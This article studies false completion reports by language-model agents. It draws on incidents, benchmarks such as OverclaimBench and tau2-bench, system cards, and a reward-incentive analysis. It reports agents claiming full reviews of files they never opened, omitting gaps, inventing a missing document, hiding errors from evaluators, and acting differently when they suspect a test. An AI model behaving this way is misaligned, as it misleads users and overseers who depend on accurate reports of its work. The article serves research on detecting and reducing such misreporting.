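# Hallucinated completion reports in multi-agent systems: how agents claim success that did not occur and why coordination does not prevent it

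## What a completion report is and when it is false

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model plans and carries out a task over many steps, using software such as an email client, a database or a command line. When the agent stops, it usually gives a completion report, which is a statement of how the task went. The report can be a sentence ("I have cancelled your booking") or a single value in a status field. It can go to a person or to another agent, since developers often split a large job among several agents that report to one another. A completion report is false if it overstates what the agent did, whatever the cause or intent.

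*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) documents a case from February 2026 involving an agent called Ash, which ran on the language model Kimi K2.5 and had its own email account. Its owner was Chris Wendler. Natalie Shapira emailed Ash a fictional password and asked it to keep the secret. Ash then revealed on a Discord channel that a secret existed, though not what it was, and Shapira asked it to delete the email. Ash's mail program had no delete command. Ash told her so and offered alternatives, including a reset of the whole account, which it warned would delete every email. Shapira asked for the reset and confirmed the request when Ash checked with her. Ash ran the reset and announced, "Email account RESET completed."

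The reset removed only the mail setup on Ash's own machine. Ash could no longer read its mail, but the messages were still stored with the email provider, Proton. Although Ash claimed to have deleted the secret, Wendler found the email still in the mailbox on Proton's site. The next day Ash published a post on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, with the line "Nuclear options work". A day later, acquaintances told the researchers that another agent had put Ash on a list of "arrests" for having "accessed and deleted confidential information", although the deletion had never happened.

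Ash was one of six agents in the study. They ran for two weeks on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to memory, tools and messaging channels, and they had real email accounts, file storage and command-line access. Twenty AI researchers talked to them and tried to break them. The web edition of *Agents of Chaos* adds that the setup did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations, which advise against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent's channels. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that serious failures exist in this deliberately hostile setting, and one concrete case is enough for that. They did not set out to estimate how often such failures occur, which requires benchmarks that run fixed sets of tasks many times.

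The case does show why a false completion report is a different problem from a chatbot's wrong answer. An agent that misreports its actions leaves behind what Shapira and colleagues call "a false record of system state", and people or other agents may base later decisions on that record.

### Tool calls, transcripts and subagents

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it makes a tool call, which is a structured request such as a shell command or an instruction to a calendar program. The surrounding software runs the request and returns the result as text, which the model reads before writing its next request. *MCAIR* (Xu, Song et al., 2026) describes a run as a sequence of steps, each consisting of reasoning, an action and an observation of the result. In the last step, the final report replaces the observation. The full record of messages, tool calls and tool results is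 called the transcript, but users increasingly read only the final report.

In a multi-agent system, a coordinator (also called an orchestrator) assigns parts of a job to agents called subagents, collects their reports and decides when the whole job is finished. The coordinator can be an agent itself or an ordinary program. Several commercial coding tools work this way. In the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic says that a subagent runs in its own conversation, that its tool calls and their results stay there, and that only its final message returns to the parent. A subagent can therefore go through dozens of files without filling up the main conversation with their contents.

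The coordinator gets the subagent's report without the transcript behind it. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* when they measured which files a team of agents had read. The coding tools stored the subagents' activity separately, so the researchers had to merge those records into the main transcript before they could count the files.

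### An invented example: twelve databases

Suppose someone asks a coordinator to back up 12 databases, and the coordinator starts a subagent for each one. Eleven backups finish. For the twelfth, the backup tool returns a timeout error and no backup file appears in storage, but the subagent still reports "success". The coordinator receives twelve "success" messages and announces "all 12 backed up", which a reviewer then reads.

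We can now compare three things for the twelfth database. The environment state is the facts the task was meant to change, here the contents of the storage, where the file is missing. The subagent's transcript contains a timeout error, and the report consists of the word "success".

The state and the transcript agree in this example, but they can differ because an agent never has direct access to the state. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) models an agent's work as a decision process under partial observation. The agent forms a belief about the environment's true state from observations that show only part of it, and its actions change that state only with some probability. In the paper's illustration, a command to turn off the lights works 90% of the time, and in the other 10% a network delay or system error leaves them on. An agent that issues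 the command and assumes it worked will sometimes report that the lights are off when they are still on.

### False success, overclaim, omission and honest failure

Researchers have defined false reports in different ways, depending mainly on what they compare the report with.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compares an agent's completion report with the environment state. A false success is a claim of completion that the state contradicts. For example, an airline agent tells a customer that it has updated the reservation and refunded $686 to their card, but the database has no record of this. Detecting a false success requires a state check, which reads the environment directly instead of relying on the agent's account. In tau2-bench, a collection of simulated customer-service tasks, a program compares the final state with the one the task required.

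A completion report can be as simple as a value in a status field. In AppWorld, where agents do chores in simulated personal apps such as email and payments, an agent ends its run by writing "success" or "fail" into such a field. Advani counts a false success when the field contains "success" and the benchmark's own tests fail. Two of the four agent designs in that data had to be left out because they wrote "success" every time they finished, regardless of the outcome. Such a report carries no information about the work, although anyone reading the field would take it for a result.

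Smyth and colleagues compare the report with the agent's own transcript instead. They define an overclaim as a final response that asserts an action or a level of completion that the evidence in the agent's own context contradicts, such as a claim to have read a file that the agent never opened. They asked agents to review sets of files and counted a file as touched if even one line unique to it had appeared in a tool result, a generous standard that an agent can meet by skimming every file. They recorded an overclaim only when the agent explicitly claimed to have read files in full, had left at least one of them untouched, and gave no caveat that covered the gap.

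An agent can also mislead without saying anything false. If it skipped some files and its answer neither mentions the gap nor claims a full review, Smyth and colleagues record an omission. They class both omissions and overclaims as "misleading", which seems right because someone who asked for a review of every file and received a list of findings will assume the agent looked at every file. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark that puts agents under pressure and compares their reports with evidence of what they did, found both unsupported claims of completion and reports that omitted limitations the agent had already run into.

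Finally, an agent can fail and admit it. Advani calls this honest failure, which includes messages such as "I'm unable to apply that override" or a handover to a human. The user still has no refund but knows it. The boundary is not always clear in practice. Advani sorted closing messages by searching for phrases typical of success and of failure, and about a fifth of the failed tau2-bench runs matched both sets or neither.

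### The formal version

Xu and colleagues put the comparison into two numbers. Let x be the user's instruction, τ the run up to and including its last step, and R the final report. Then:

- φ_exec(x, τ) is 1 if the run supports the conclusion that the agent completed x as required, and 0 if it does not.
- φ_report(x, R) is 1 if the report claims or strongly implies that the agent completed x, and 0 if it does not.

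The run is faithful when the two values are equal. It is unfaithful when

φ_exec(x, τ) < φ_report(x, R),

which, with only 0 and 1 available, means 0 for the execution and 1 for the report. The subagent with the timeout is such a case. Had it reported the timeout, both values would be 0 and the run would count as faithful, so honest failure is on the same side of the line as real success. The remaining combination, 1 for the execution and 0 for the report, describes an agent that did the work and did not claim it. Xu and colleagues leave that one aside.

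The words "as required" matter in this definition. Suppose an agent cannot open the file it was supposed to summarise and summarises a web page on the same subject instead. Under this definition, the agent is faithful if it discloses the substitution and unfaithful if it lets the user think the summary came from the file, even if the summary is identical in both cases.

The definition is binary. A coordinator with eleven backups out of twelve gets a 0 for execution, the same as one with none, and "all 12 backed up" is equally unfaithful in both cases. This is reasonable for the yes-or-no detector Xu and colleagues were building, but it would be a poor measure of how much damage a false report does.

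### Where the definitions come apart

In the original example, the subagent's report matches neither the state nor the transcript. With small changes to the story, a report can match one but not the other. The example and the variants that follow are all invented.

| What happens to the twelfth database | What the subagent reports | Compared with the state | Compared with the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
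| The backup times out | "Success" | False success | Overclaim |
| The tool returns "success" but writes no file | "The tool returned success; backup done" | False success | No overclaim |
| The subagent never starts a backup, but a nightly job has already saved one | "I ran the backup" | The backup exists | Overclaim |
| The backup times out | "Timed out, no backup" | Honest failure | Honest failure |
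| The backup times out | "The log is in the usual folder" | Omission | Omission |

The second row is the difficult case because the subagent has truthfully passed on what the tool returned, yet there is still no backup. A perfect audit of the transcript would find nothing wrong. The formula of Xu and colleagues would not detect the problem either, since φ_exec depends on what the run appears to support. This difficulty did not arise in their data because, for the failure cases, they restricted the tools so that the agent could not complete the task as required, and they knew the right value in advance.

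The case in the third row is more plausible than it looks. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files under review because an agent that reads only some of the files might still find everything that matters. Such an agent does good work but gives a false account of how it did it, which a check on the outcome alone would miss.

Ash probably belongs in the second row. The claim about the secret was false, as the mailbox showed. But the reset command had run, and Ash had said beforehand that the command would delete all the emails. Nothing in the published account suggests that Ash had evidence to the contrary when it made the claim.

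Teams of agents also raise the question of whose transcripts to use. The coordinator's announcement, "all 12 backed up", is a false success on any reading, but whether it is also an overclaim depends on which transcripts count as the record. The coordinator's own transcript contains twelve "success" messages and fully supports the announcement. The subagents' transcripts, which Smyth and colleagues included when they counted files, contain a timeout error that contradicts it.

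### Why "hallucinated" is a loose label

None of these definitions requires a finding about intent. Smyth and colleagues state that theirs "requires no inference about intent", and Xu and colleagues treat unfaithfulness as a mismatch between report and run, not as evidence of deliberate deception. They were responding to Guo and colleagues' *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), which uses the stronger word "deception" and whose definition they adapted. In the paper's worst cases, an agent that could not download a document wrote one itself, saved it under the requested filename and analysed it as though it were the original.

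"Hallucinated" has the opposite drawback because it suggests an innocent mistake. For language models in general, a hallucination is text that departs from the user's input or from facts about the world. Lin and colleagues extend the term for agents to cover fictitious or erroneous operations in reasoning, execution, perception, memory and communication, which includes most of what can go wrong. Advani allows that false success "can be viewed as a form of hallucination about task completion", but notes that the agent's own tool outputs and the state of the environment trigger it, rather than purely internal generation. The label fits an overclaim even less well, because the evidence against the claim is already in the agent's context. It also doesn't fit a subagent that passes on a tool's mistaken "success", because the subagent has not made anything up.

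## How often agents report work they did not do

Published rates of false completion reports run from less than 1% to more than 75%. Much of this spread comes from differences in the denominator. Some rates are shares of all runs, others are shares of failed runs only, and the rate in one large study is a share of programmers' complaints about their agents. The tasks also vary, from customer service to switching on a lamp in a simulated house.

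### Unread files behind a full review

Smyth and colleagues studied what agents report when a task is long but feasible, so they gave the agents working tools and all the files they needed. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five tasks, each requiring a one-page brief on a large set of files. Three of the tasks concern code: a security audit of a billing service, a review of a company's infrastructure settings, and a decision on whether to release a payments service. In the other two, the agent vets 240 files of mathematical proofs before sign-off, or turns a software team's backlog of 519 documents into a plan for the team's next few weeks. The prompts contain no pressure to cheat. They also include a request to explain how the agent scoped its review, which gives it an obvious place to mention any gap.

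An agent might skip files because it runs out of space in its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. Smyth and colleagues ruled this out for the proprietary models. The largest collection, the proofs, fills 76% of the smallest context window among those models, and no other collection fills more than 27%.

They ran 12 models 20 times on each task. Eight were proprietary and ran in their makers' own command-line tools. The other four were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and ran in Claude Code. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

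In 67.9% of the runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. In 52.8% of these 774 incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a full review. In 27.5% it did not mention the gap, and in 19.6% it admitted the gap. The table gives rounded percentages for each model.

| Model | Incomplete runs | Overclaim | Omission | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 64% | 19% | 17% |
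| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 of 100 | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 58% | 8% | 33% |
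| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 74% | 9% | 18% |

Grok-4.6 looks by far the most honest model if we count only explicit overclaims. If we also count omissions, it is level with Claude Fable 5 at about 76%, because Grok mostly didn't mention that it had left material unread, while Fable mostly claimed to have read everything. It is debatable whether the two behaviors are equally bad, but both would give a reader the same wrong idea of how much the agent had read.

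The 67.9% comes from a mechanical count of tool results. It is a cautious figure because a file counts as touched if the agent read just one of its unique lines. Agents read every unique line in only 19.3% of runs. Even among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. The split into overclaims, omissions and admissions is less mechanical because it depends on a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, acting as a judge. The judge was given the agent's final message, the saved report and a list of the files the agent had and had not touched.

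Smyth and colleagues planted 15 defects across the five tasks, including a backup job that fails silently and reports success. Runs that overclaimed missed 58.2% of the defects they could have found, compared with 32.4% for runs that touched every file.

Overclaiming does not cause agents to miss defects. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not. Runs that admitted a gap had the highest miss rate, 76.8%, but anyone reading those reports knew the review was partial, a warning that readers of an overclaimed report do not get.

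The benchmark's coverage rule misses some false reports because a run that opened its file cannot count as an overclaim. In a separate check, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a faulty step and asked for the usual sign-off. In some runs, the model corrected the step when restating it, didn't mention the change, and certified the proof. It also stated that it had checked the argument line by line and that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one without any.

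These numbers are not a base rate for agents' work in general, because Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to stress thorough review. They used large collections, nested folders and evidence spread over several files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably elicit the behavior. They also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have tilted the results against Anthropic's models. Each proprietary model ran in its own maker's tool, so the table compares products as much as models.

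### Claims that the final state contradicts

Advani analysed recorded runs from existing benchmarks that were not designed to provoke false reports. The larger set contains 9,876 customer-service runs on tau2-bench by eight models. The agents failed in 1,730 of these runs, and Advani classed 616 of the failures (35.6%) as false successes, 753 as honest failures and 361 as unclear.

False successes make up 45% of the 393 failures in the airline tasks and 47% of the 895 in retail, but only 3% of the 442 in telecom, where the simulated customer can also check the state. The share also varies by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. The two Anthropic models are at 30–35%.

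These labels come from a phrase search, which agreed with human labels 91.5% of the time in a sample of 200 failures. The unclear cases leave more room for error. If all of them were false successes, the share would rise from 36% to 56%.

This method may also overcount false reports to some extent. The search finds a claim that something was done, and the benchmark shows that the final state is wrong, but the claim and the error may concern different actions. An agent that issued a refund and then forgot the customer's second request could be counted with one that falsely claimed to have issued a refund.

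AppWorld avoids this dependence on wording because its agents report through a status field. Advani found false successes in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with a usable status. This is the highest of the headline rates, but it is weak evidence about current agents because the models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder) are several generations old. Advani also excluded 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without writing a status, and the two agent designs that always wrote "success".

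In physical tasks, an agent may have even less evidence of success. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks in simulated houses, such as finding an object or switching something on. The agent sees one camera image per step and gets no signal that an action has worked. It must end the task with a report, which a program compares with the hidden state of the house. If the agent runs out of steps before reporting, the task counts as failed even when the house is in the right state.

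Chen and colleagues give a detailed breakdown for ten of the models. Claude Sonnet 4 ended 69.9% of its episodes with a false report, GPT-5.4 54.0%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.6%. These percentages are not comparable with Advani's because they are shares of all episodes, including the successful ones. They also cover slightly more than completion reports, since some tasks only ask about an object's state, such as whether it is on or off, and a wrong answer counts as a false report.

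A model can have a low rate of false reports in this test because it often makes no report. InternVL3.5-38B ended 66.1% of its episodes without reporting and succeeded in 17.4%, so at most about a sixth of its episodes could have ended in a false report. It often reached the goal and then kept moving around.

Across the ten models, 65–88% of false success reports came from agents that had made zero progress, meaning they had neither moved closer to the target nor changed anything relevant. Chen and colleagues cannot tell whether these agents misjudged the situation or used the report as a default way to end the task.

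Chen and colleagues tested whether better information about actions would help, by telling the agent when an object was out of reach or its path was blocked. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 percentage points, but its episodes without any report rose by 8.5 points and its success rate rose by only 0.9. GPT-5.4 still reported falsely in more than half of its episodes. These results come from one simulator with a compulsory report, which Chen and colleagues note may expose errors that would otherwise stay hidden.

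### The same runs give different rates

The effect of the denominator is easiest to see by splitting the overall rate in two:

false reports among all runs = (share of runs that fail) × (share of failures reported as success)

An agent can therefore lower its overall rate by failing less often or by admitting more of its failures. We can apply the formula to OverclaimBench and to Advani's tau2-bench data. In OverclaimBench, "fail" means leaving a file untouched, and a false report is an explicit overclaim.

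| | OverclaimBench | tau2-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that failed or stayed incomplete | 67.9% | 17.5% |
| False reports among those runs | 52.8% | 35.6% |
| False reports among all runs | 35.9% | 6.2% |
| False reports among claims of success | at least 53% | at least 7% |

The two settings look fairly similar in the second row but differ nearly sixfold in the third. Most of that difference arises because the agents finished far more of the customer-service tasks than of the file reviews.

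The last row, the share of success claims that are false, is probably the most useful one for a coordinator or person deciding how far to trust a report of "done". Neither study reports this share, but the published counts give a lower bound. In OverclaimBench, 409 runs falsely claimed a full review and 366 runs touched every file. Even if all 366 also claimed a full review, more than half of the claims would be false. The same calculation for tau2-bench, with 616 false successes and 8,146 successful runs, gives 7%. The true shares are higher if some successful agents never said that they had succeeded.

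The choice of denominator can also reverse a ranking. Claude Sonnet 5 overclaimed in 48 of its 100 runs and Qwen3.8-27B in 42. But Qwen had fewer incomplete runs, and it claimed a full review in 74% of them, compared with 64% for Sonnet.

On AppWorld, agents falsely reported success in 88.2% of their failures on the easiest tasks, compared with 70.1% on the hardest. Agents normally fail easy tasks less often, so they could still misreport a smaller share of easy tasks overall.

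The studies would not be fully comparable even with a common denominator, because they count different behavior. An agent that hands over its findings without mentioning the files it skipped is misleading by Smyth and colleagues' standard. A phrase search like Advani's might find neither a success phrase nor a failure phrase in the same kind of message and classify it as unclear.

### Everyday use and training

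Benchmarks don't show how often people encounter false reports in ordinary work. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for them in 20,574 sessions in which programmers used coding agents on real projects between September 2024 and April 2026. They counted a false report only if the programmer objected to it in the conversation.

A language model extracted possible episodes from the logs, and a second pass threw out almost half of them as unsupported, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% genuine. In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent had misreported its own work. Typically, the agent said a feature worked and the programmer immediately found that it did not, or the agent reported that an upload, test or deployment had succeeded when it had not.

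This percentage is a share of complaints, and it amounts to about 3,600 episodes, or 18 for every 100 sessions. The number of false reports is almost certainly higher, since programmers who believe a false report have no reason to object to it, and others may notice the problem and fix the code without complaining. The logs come only from people who chose to make their sessions public, a group that Tang and colleagues think skews toward early adopters.

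Misreporting made up a larger share of the complaints in command-line tools (26.66%) than in code editors (20.36%). People tend to give command-line agents broader tasks and watch each step less closely, but the agents and the tasks also differ, so the comparison can't show how much supervision matters.

The lowest rates come from AI laboratories. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, includes a check on reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards. On tasks that earlier models had also trained on, an automated classifier flagged 0.18% of Mythos 5.1's episodes as having a final report that contradicted what the model had done.

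The 0.18% figure is far below the 39% of all its OverclaimBench runs in which Claude Fable 5, a close predecessor, overclaimed. This is partly because Anthropic built the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, so its figure is closer to a minimum than to an estimate. The training tasks also cover a broad mix and were not chosen to produce overclaims. Neither number should be treated as the model's "real" rate of false reporting.

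According to Smyth and colleagues, the GPT-5.6 system card also lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors OpenAI found while monitoring coding traffic.

### Do newer models report more honestly?

On several of Anthropic's own measures, newer models are less likely to report work they did not do. The training classifier allows a reasonably fair comparison because the models share tasks. Its rate was 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two earliest models in the comparison, and between 0.16% and 0.30% for more recent ones. Mythos 5.1, at 0.18%, is near the bottom of that range but not clearly ahead of its immediate predecessors, so most of the improvement came before it.

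The drop is much larger in a test in which models summarise a coding session with failing tests and missing features. According to Digital Applied's (2026) review of the Claude Fable 5 system card, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

Fable 5 almost always admitted failing tests, but on OverclaimBench it claimed a full review in 74% of its incomplete file reviews. This suggests that honesty depends heavily on the task. The difference may be because a failed test leaves an error message in the session. An unopened file leaves no such trace, so to report it the agent has to compare what it did with what the user asked for.

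Anthropic also runs a broad behavioral audit of each new model. In about 4,100 sessions, one model sets up scenarios meant to draw out bad behavior, and another scores the response on several dozen measures. One measure, false completion claims, covers saying that a task is complete, successful or verified when it is not. Mythos 5.1 scored better on this measure than earlier models. Anthropic describes it as broadly similar to recent models on most of the other measures of misleading users, which include important omissions and failure to disclose lazy behavior. A benchmark that counts only explicit false claims would therefore overstate the improvement in what users learn about unfinished work.

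Anthropic warns that the audit's absolute scores are hard to interpret because they depend on the choice of scenarios, and recommends using them mainly to compare models. It also acknowledges that the audit has limited coverage of very long tasks and of multi-agent work, in which the investigating model plays the other agents.

OverclaimBench includes stronger and weaker models from the same families, though it does not test successive generations. Smyth and colleagues found no effect of capability on how often incomplete reviews were misleading in either the Claude or the GPT family. Requiring the use of subagents did not solve the problem either. They also note that OpenAI had earlier tried to reduce false claims by its o3 model by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models came out later, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were misleading.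 This suggests that the effect of the training did not carry over very far. It does not show that the training failed, since admitting that a task is impossible differs from admitting that one skipped part of a possible task.

In developers' complaints from February 2025 to April 2026, Tang and colleagues found that breakdowns of all kinds became less frequent per user message, while misreporting made up a growing share of them. False reports did not necessarily become more common, because breakdowns overall were declining. The rise in share was not statistically significant within code editors or command-line tools taken separately, so part of it may reflect the growing number of command-line sessions in the data. Still, the agents seem to have improved faster at writing correct code than at describing what they had done.

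Comparisons with the newest models are also difficult because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, suspected more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict.

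Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity for awareness of being tested. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, that activity linked this awareness to a concrete choice the model made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. As cheema points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the system card offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behavior, or even in which direction. If models report more carefully when they suspect a test, audit scores could improve partly because models have become better at recognizing audits. Smyth and colleagues raise the same possibility for their own benchmark, in which case agents would overclaim even more often when they think nobody is checking.

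## Why a single agent reports success after failing

Some false reports begin as ordinary mistakes. An agent knows its environment only through the output of its tools, which can be missing, misleading or out of date by the time the agent writes its report. But agents also report success when their own transcripts contain clear evidence of failure. Mistakes alone don't explain these cases well, and several researchers suspect that training rewards reports that merely look successful.

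### Mistakes during a run

Tools can fail without producing an error message. An empty search result might mean that no matching record exists or that the search broke, and the agent has to guess which. Even when a tool does return an error, *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* suggests that agents often treat a message such as "file not found" as a minor glitch, because it is only another line of text, with no penalty attached and no instruction on how to respond. The agent then continues as though the tool had worked and fills in the missing content itself.

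An agent can also mistake an accepted request for a finished change. Many online services confirm that they have received a request before they carry it out. Suppose a shop's refund system replies "accepted", puts the refund in a queue and rejects it an hour later. If the agent reports "refund issued" after the first reply, nothing in its transcript contradicts the claim, and the agent has probably stopped work by the time the rejection arrives.

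In other runs, the agent never attempts the change. Advani searched the AppWorld runs for sequences of calls that distinguish false successes from honest failures. Before a false success, the agent had typically only looked up information, for example by fetching a list of payments several times, and then declared the task complete. Agents that admitted failure had more often attempted a change and retried it, for example by placing the same order two or three times.

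False successes made up 94.5% of the failures in tasks involving the music app Spotify, but 65.2% in tasks involving Amazon. This may be because an agent using Amazon has to place orders and make payments, and a rejected order usually produces an error. Much of the work in Spotify tasks is reading data, which gives the agent no such signal.

Giving up early does not explain every false claim of success. On the easiest AppWorld tasks, agents that falsely claimed success had made 23 calls on average, compared with 37 for those that admitted failure. On the hardest tasks, the agents that falsely claimed success had made more calls, averaging 51 compared with 34.

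### A login that ended in a logout

A developer's test of browser agents produced an unusually clear example of an agent misreading a new page. The agent had to log in to a practice website. The site replaces its "Login" link with a "Logout" link once a visitor has logged in, so a program can check the result by looking for the word "Logout".

An agent running on Llama-3.3-70B entered a username and password and clicked the login button. It was now logged in and should have stopped. Instead, it clicked the "Logout" link and gave the reason "Logout link is present, indicating a successful login." The click logged it out, and the "Login" link came back. The agent's final report was "Login link is present, indicating a successful login."

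The agent correctly reasoned that the "Logout" link showed the login had worked. It then mistakenly clicked the link when it had no work left to do. In its final report, it repeated its earlier reasoning almost word for word, although the page now showed the opposite. An agent running on Mistral Small made the same observation at the same point, stopped, and gave a true report.

The Llama agent ended 34 of 89 runs this way. The developer then added three harmless links at the top of the page, so that "Logout" was no longer the first one, and none of the 26 further runs produced a false report. The change moved the harmful link away from where the agent tended to click, but it did not teach the agent to recognize that it had finished. The sample is small, and nobody can extend it because the provider has since withdrawn the model.

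In another variation, the developer ended the session halfway through the task, which brought the login page back. Mistral Small reported this in 18 of 20 runs. The same model usually reported success when its failure was less obvious, such as adding the wrong number of elements to a page. An agent that reports obvious failures may therefore still be unreliable about failures it has to check for.

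Reasoning models can also report false successes, even though writing out their thoughts before they answer should give them a chance to catch such errors. Advani read the thoughts of Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, the model with the highest share of false successes on tau2-bench. The model reasoned that the requested action should have worked, without checking the state of the environment, and then told the customer that it had. Its thoughts averaged 1,274 characters in these runs, compared with 486 for other models. Advani draws the conclusion only for this model and benchmark, but it shows that longer reasoning does not necessarily include more checking.

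### What training rewards

In reinforcement learning, a grader assigns the rewards, and it can be a person, a program or another language model. If the grader sees only the agent's report, a convincing false report of success gets the same reward as a true one, and an honest admission of failure may get less.

To see how strong this incentive can be, suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, completes 60 and fails 40. Each completed task earns 1 point, and each failure the agent admits earns 0.2 points as some credit for honesty. The table compares an agent that always reports truthfully with one that always reports success.

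| How the grader works | Truthful agent | Agent that always reports success |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only the report | 68 | 100 |
| Checks the state in a quarter of runs; a false report it catches earns 0 | 68 | 90 |
| Checks a quarter of runs; a false report it catches costs 1 point | 68 | 80 |
| Checks half of the runs; a false report it catches costs 1 point | 68 | 60 |
| Checks every run; any failure earns 0, admitted or not | 60 | 60 |

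More generally, let h be the reward for an honest admission, c the share of runs that the grader checks, and k the penalty for a false report that it catches. After a failure, a false report earns (1 − c) − ck on average and an admission earns h. The false report pays better whenever

c < (1 − h) / (1 + k).

With the numbers above (h = 0.2 and k = 1), the grader has to check more than 40% of runs before honesty pays.

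In the last row of the table, the grader never makes a mistake and both agents score 60, so the reward gives the model no reason to prefer an honest failure report to a false one. Better checking removes the advantage of false reports, but to reward honesty, the developer also has to score an admitted failure above a concealed one.

### When the evaluator sees only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proved a general result about this kind of incentive. It studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method in which people compare pairs of a model's runs and training steers the model toward the kind they prefer. The paper assumes that these people see only some of what happened, such as a log file, and form a belief about the rest, whereas earlier theory assumed that they see everything.

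In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to install two pieces of graphics software, and the evaluator sees only the log. When installing the second, the agent can add an instruction that discards error messages. If the log doesn't mention the second program, the agent may have skipped it, or tried, failed and hidden the error. An evaluator who thinks hiding is unlikely will prefer this log to one with a visible error, so training teaches the agent to hide errors.

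To state the result, let G(s) be the true value of a run s, and let G_obs(s) be the value that the evaluator would expect after seeing only the observable part. Standard training maximizes the average of G_obs, written J_obs, when it should maximize the average of G, written J. The evaluator's possible errors are

- overestimation: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))
- underestimation: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)).

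Lang and colleagues compare two policies, or rules for choosing actions. The trained policy is best by J_obs, and the other is best by the true value J. The comparison assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. If neither policy is best by both standards, the trained policy must show at least one of two faults relative to the other. In deceptive inflation, it raises the average overestimation and scores better by J_obs. In overjustification, it lowers the average underestimation but also lowers J. For example, an agent overjustifies when it fills the log with unwanted detail to prove that it did the work.

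The proof uses the fact that, for any policy, J_obs − J equals the average E⁺ minus the average E⁻. The trained policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so this difference is larger for the trained policy. It must therefore have a higher average E⁺, a lower average E⁻, or both. Together with the changes in J_obs and J, these are the two faults.

The theorem does not directly cover completion reports, because Lang and colleagues assume that what the evaluator sees depends only on the state of the environment. They set aside systems that tell people how their actions turned out, such as an AI that manages someone's money and falsely tells them the money is growing. The incentive to mislead is probably at least as strong in that case, since writing a false sentence takes less work than hiding an error message.

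The evaluator in the model also doesn't know how the agent tends to behave. If the evaluator knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, J_obs would equal J and the problem would disappear. Graders who knew how often an agent's "done" is false could discount it, but they would need to check some of the work to learn that rate.

Lang and colleagues also tested a learning algorithm that accounts for what the evaluator can't see. It found the best policy in three of four small test settings. In the fourth, it still learned to hide errors because the evaluator's choices did not contain enough information to rule this out.

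### Specification gaming or goal misgeneralization

One way training could produce false reports is specification gaming, in which a model exploits a gap between what the reward measures and what the developers want. If the grader cannot distinguish a completed task from a false claim of completion, some false reports earn full marks and training reinforces them.

In goal misgeneralization, the reward is correct throughout training, but the model learns a different goal that happens to match the intended one during training. Suppose every training task is feasible and the model almost always completes it. Then "do the task and announce success" earns almost the same reward as "do the task and report the result". The two goals lead to different reports only when the work fails, and the model has had almost no training on that situation.

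The most direct way to decide between these explanations is to check the training records for false reports that earned reward. A developer could also retrain the model on the same tasks with a grader that reads the environment state and penalizes false claims. If false reports had been earning reward, they should become much rarer. If training had never contained any false reports, the better grader would change little, and the developer would have to add tasks on which the agent fails.

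Specification gaming should produce false reports mostly on the kinds of tasks that graders find hard to check. Goal misgeneralization could also produce them on an easily checked task, if the agent had rarely failed at similar tasks in training.

The available evidence on why an agent reports success after failing is indirect. Anthropic's classifier detected false reports during training, so models have some experience of them. Smyth and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that reinforcement learning can make models more sensitive to what they think graders reward, sometimes at the expense of honesty. That effect is consistent with specification gaming.

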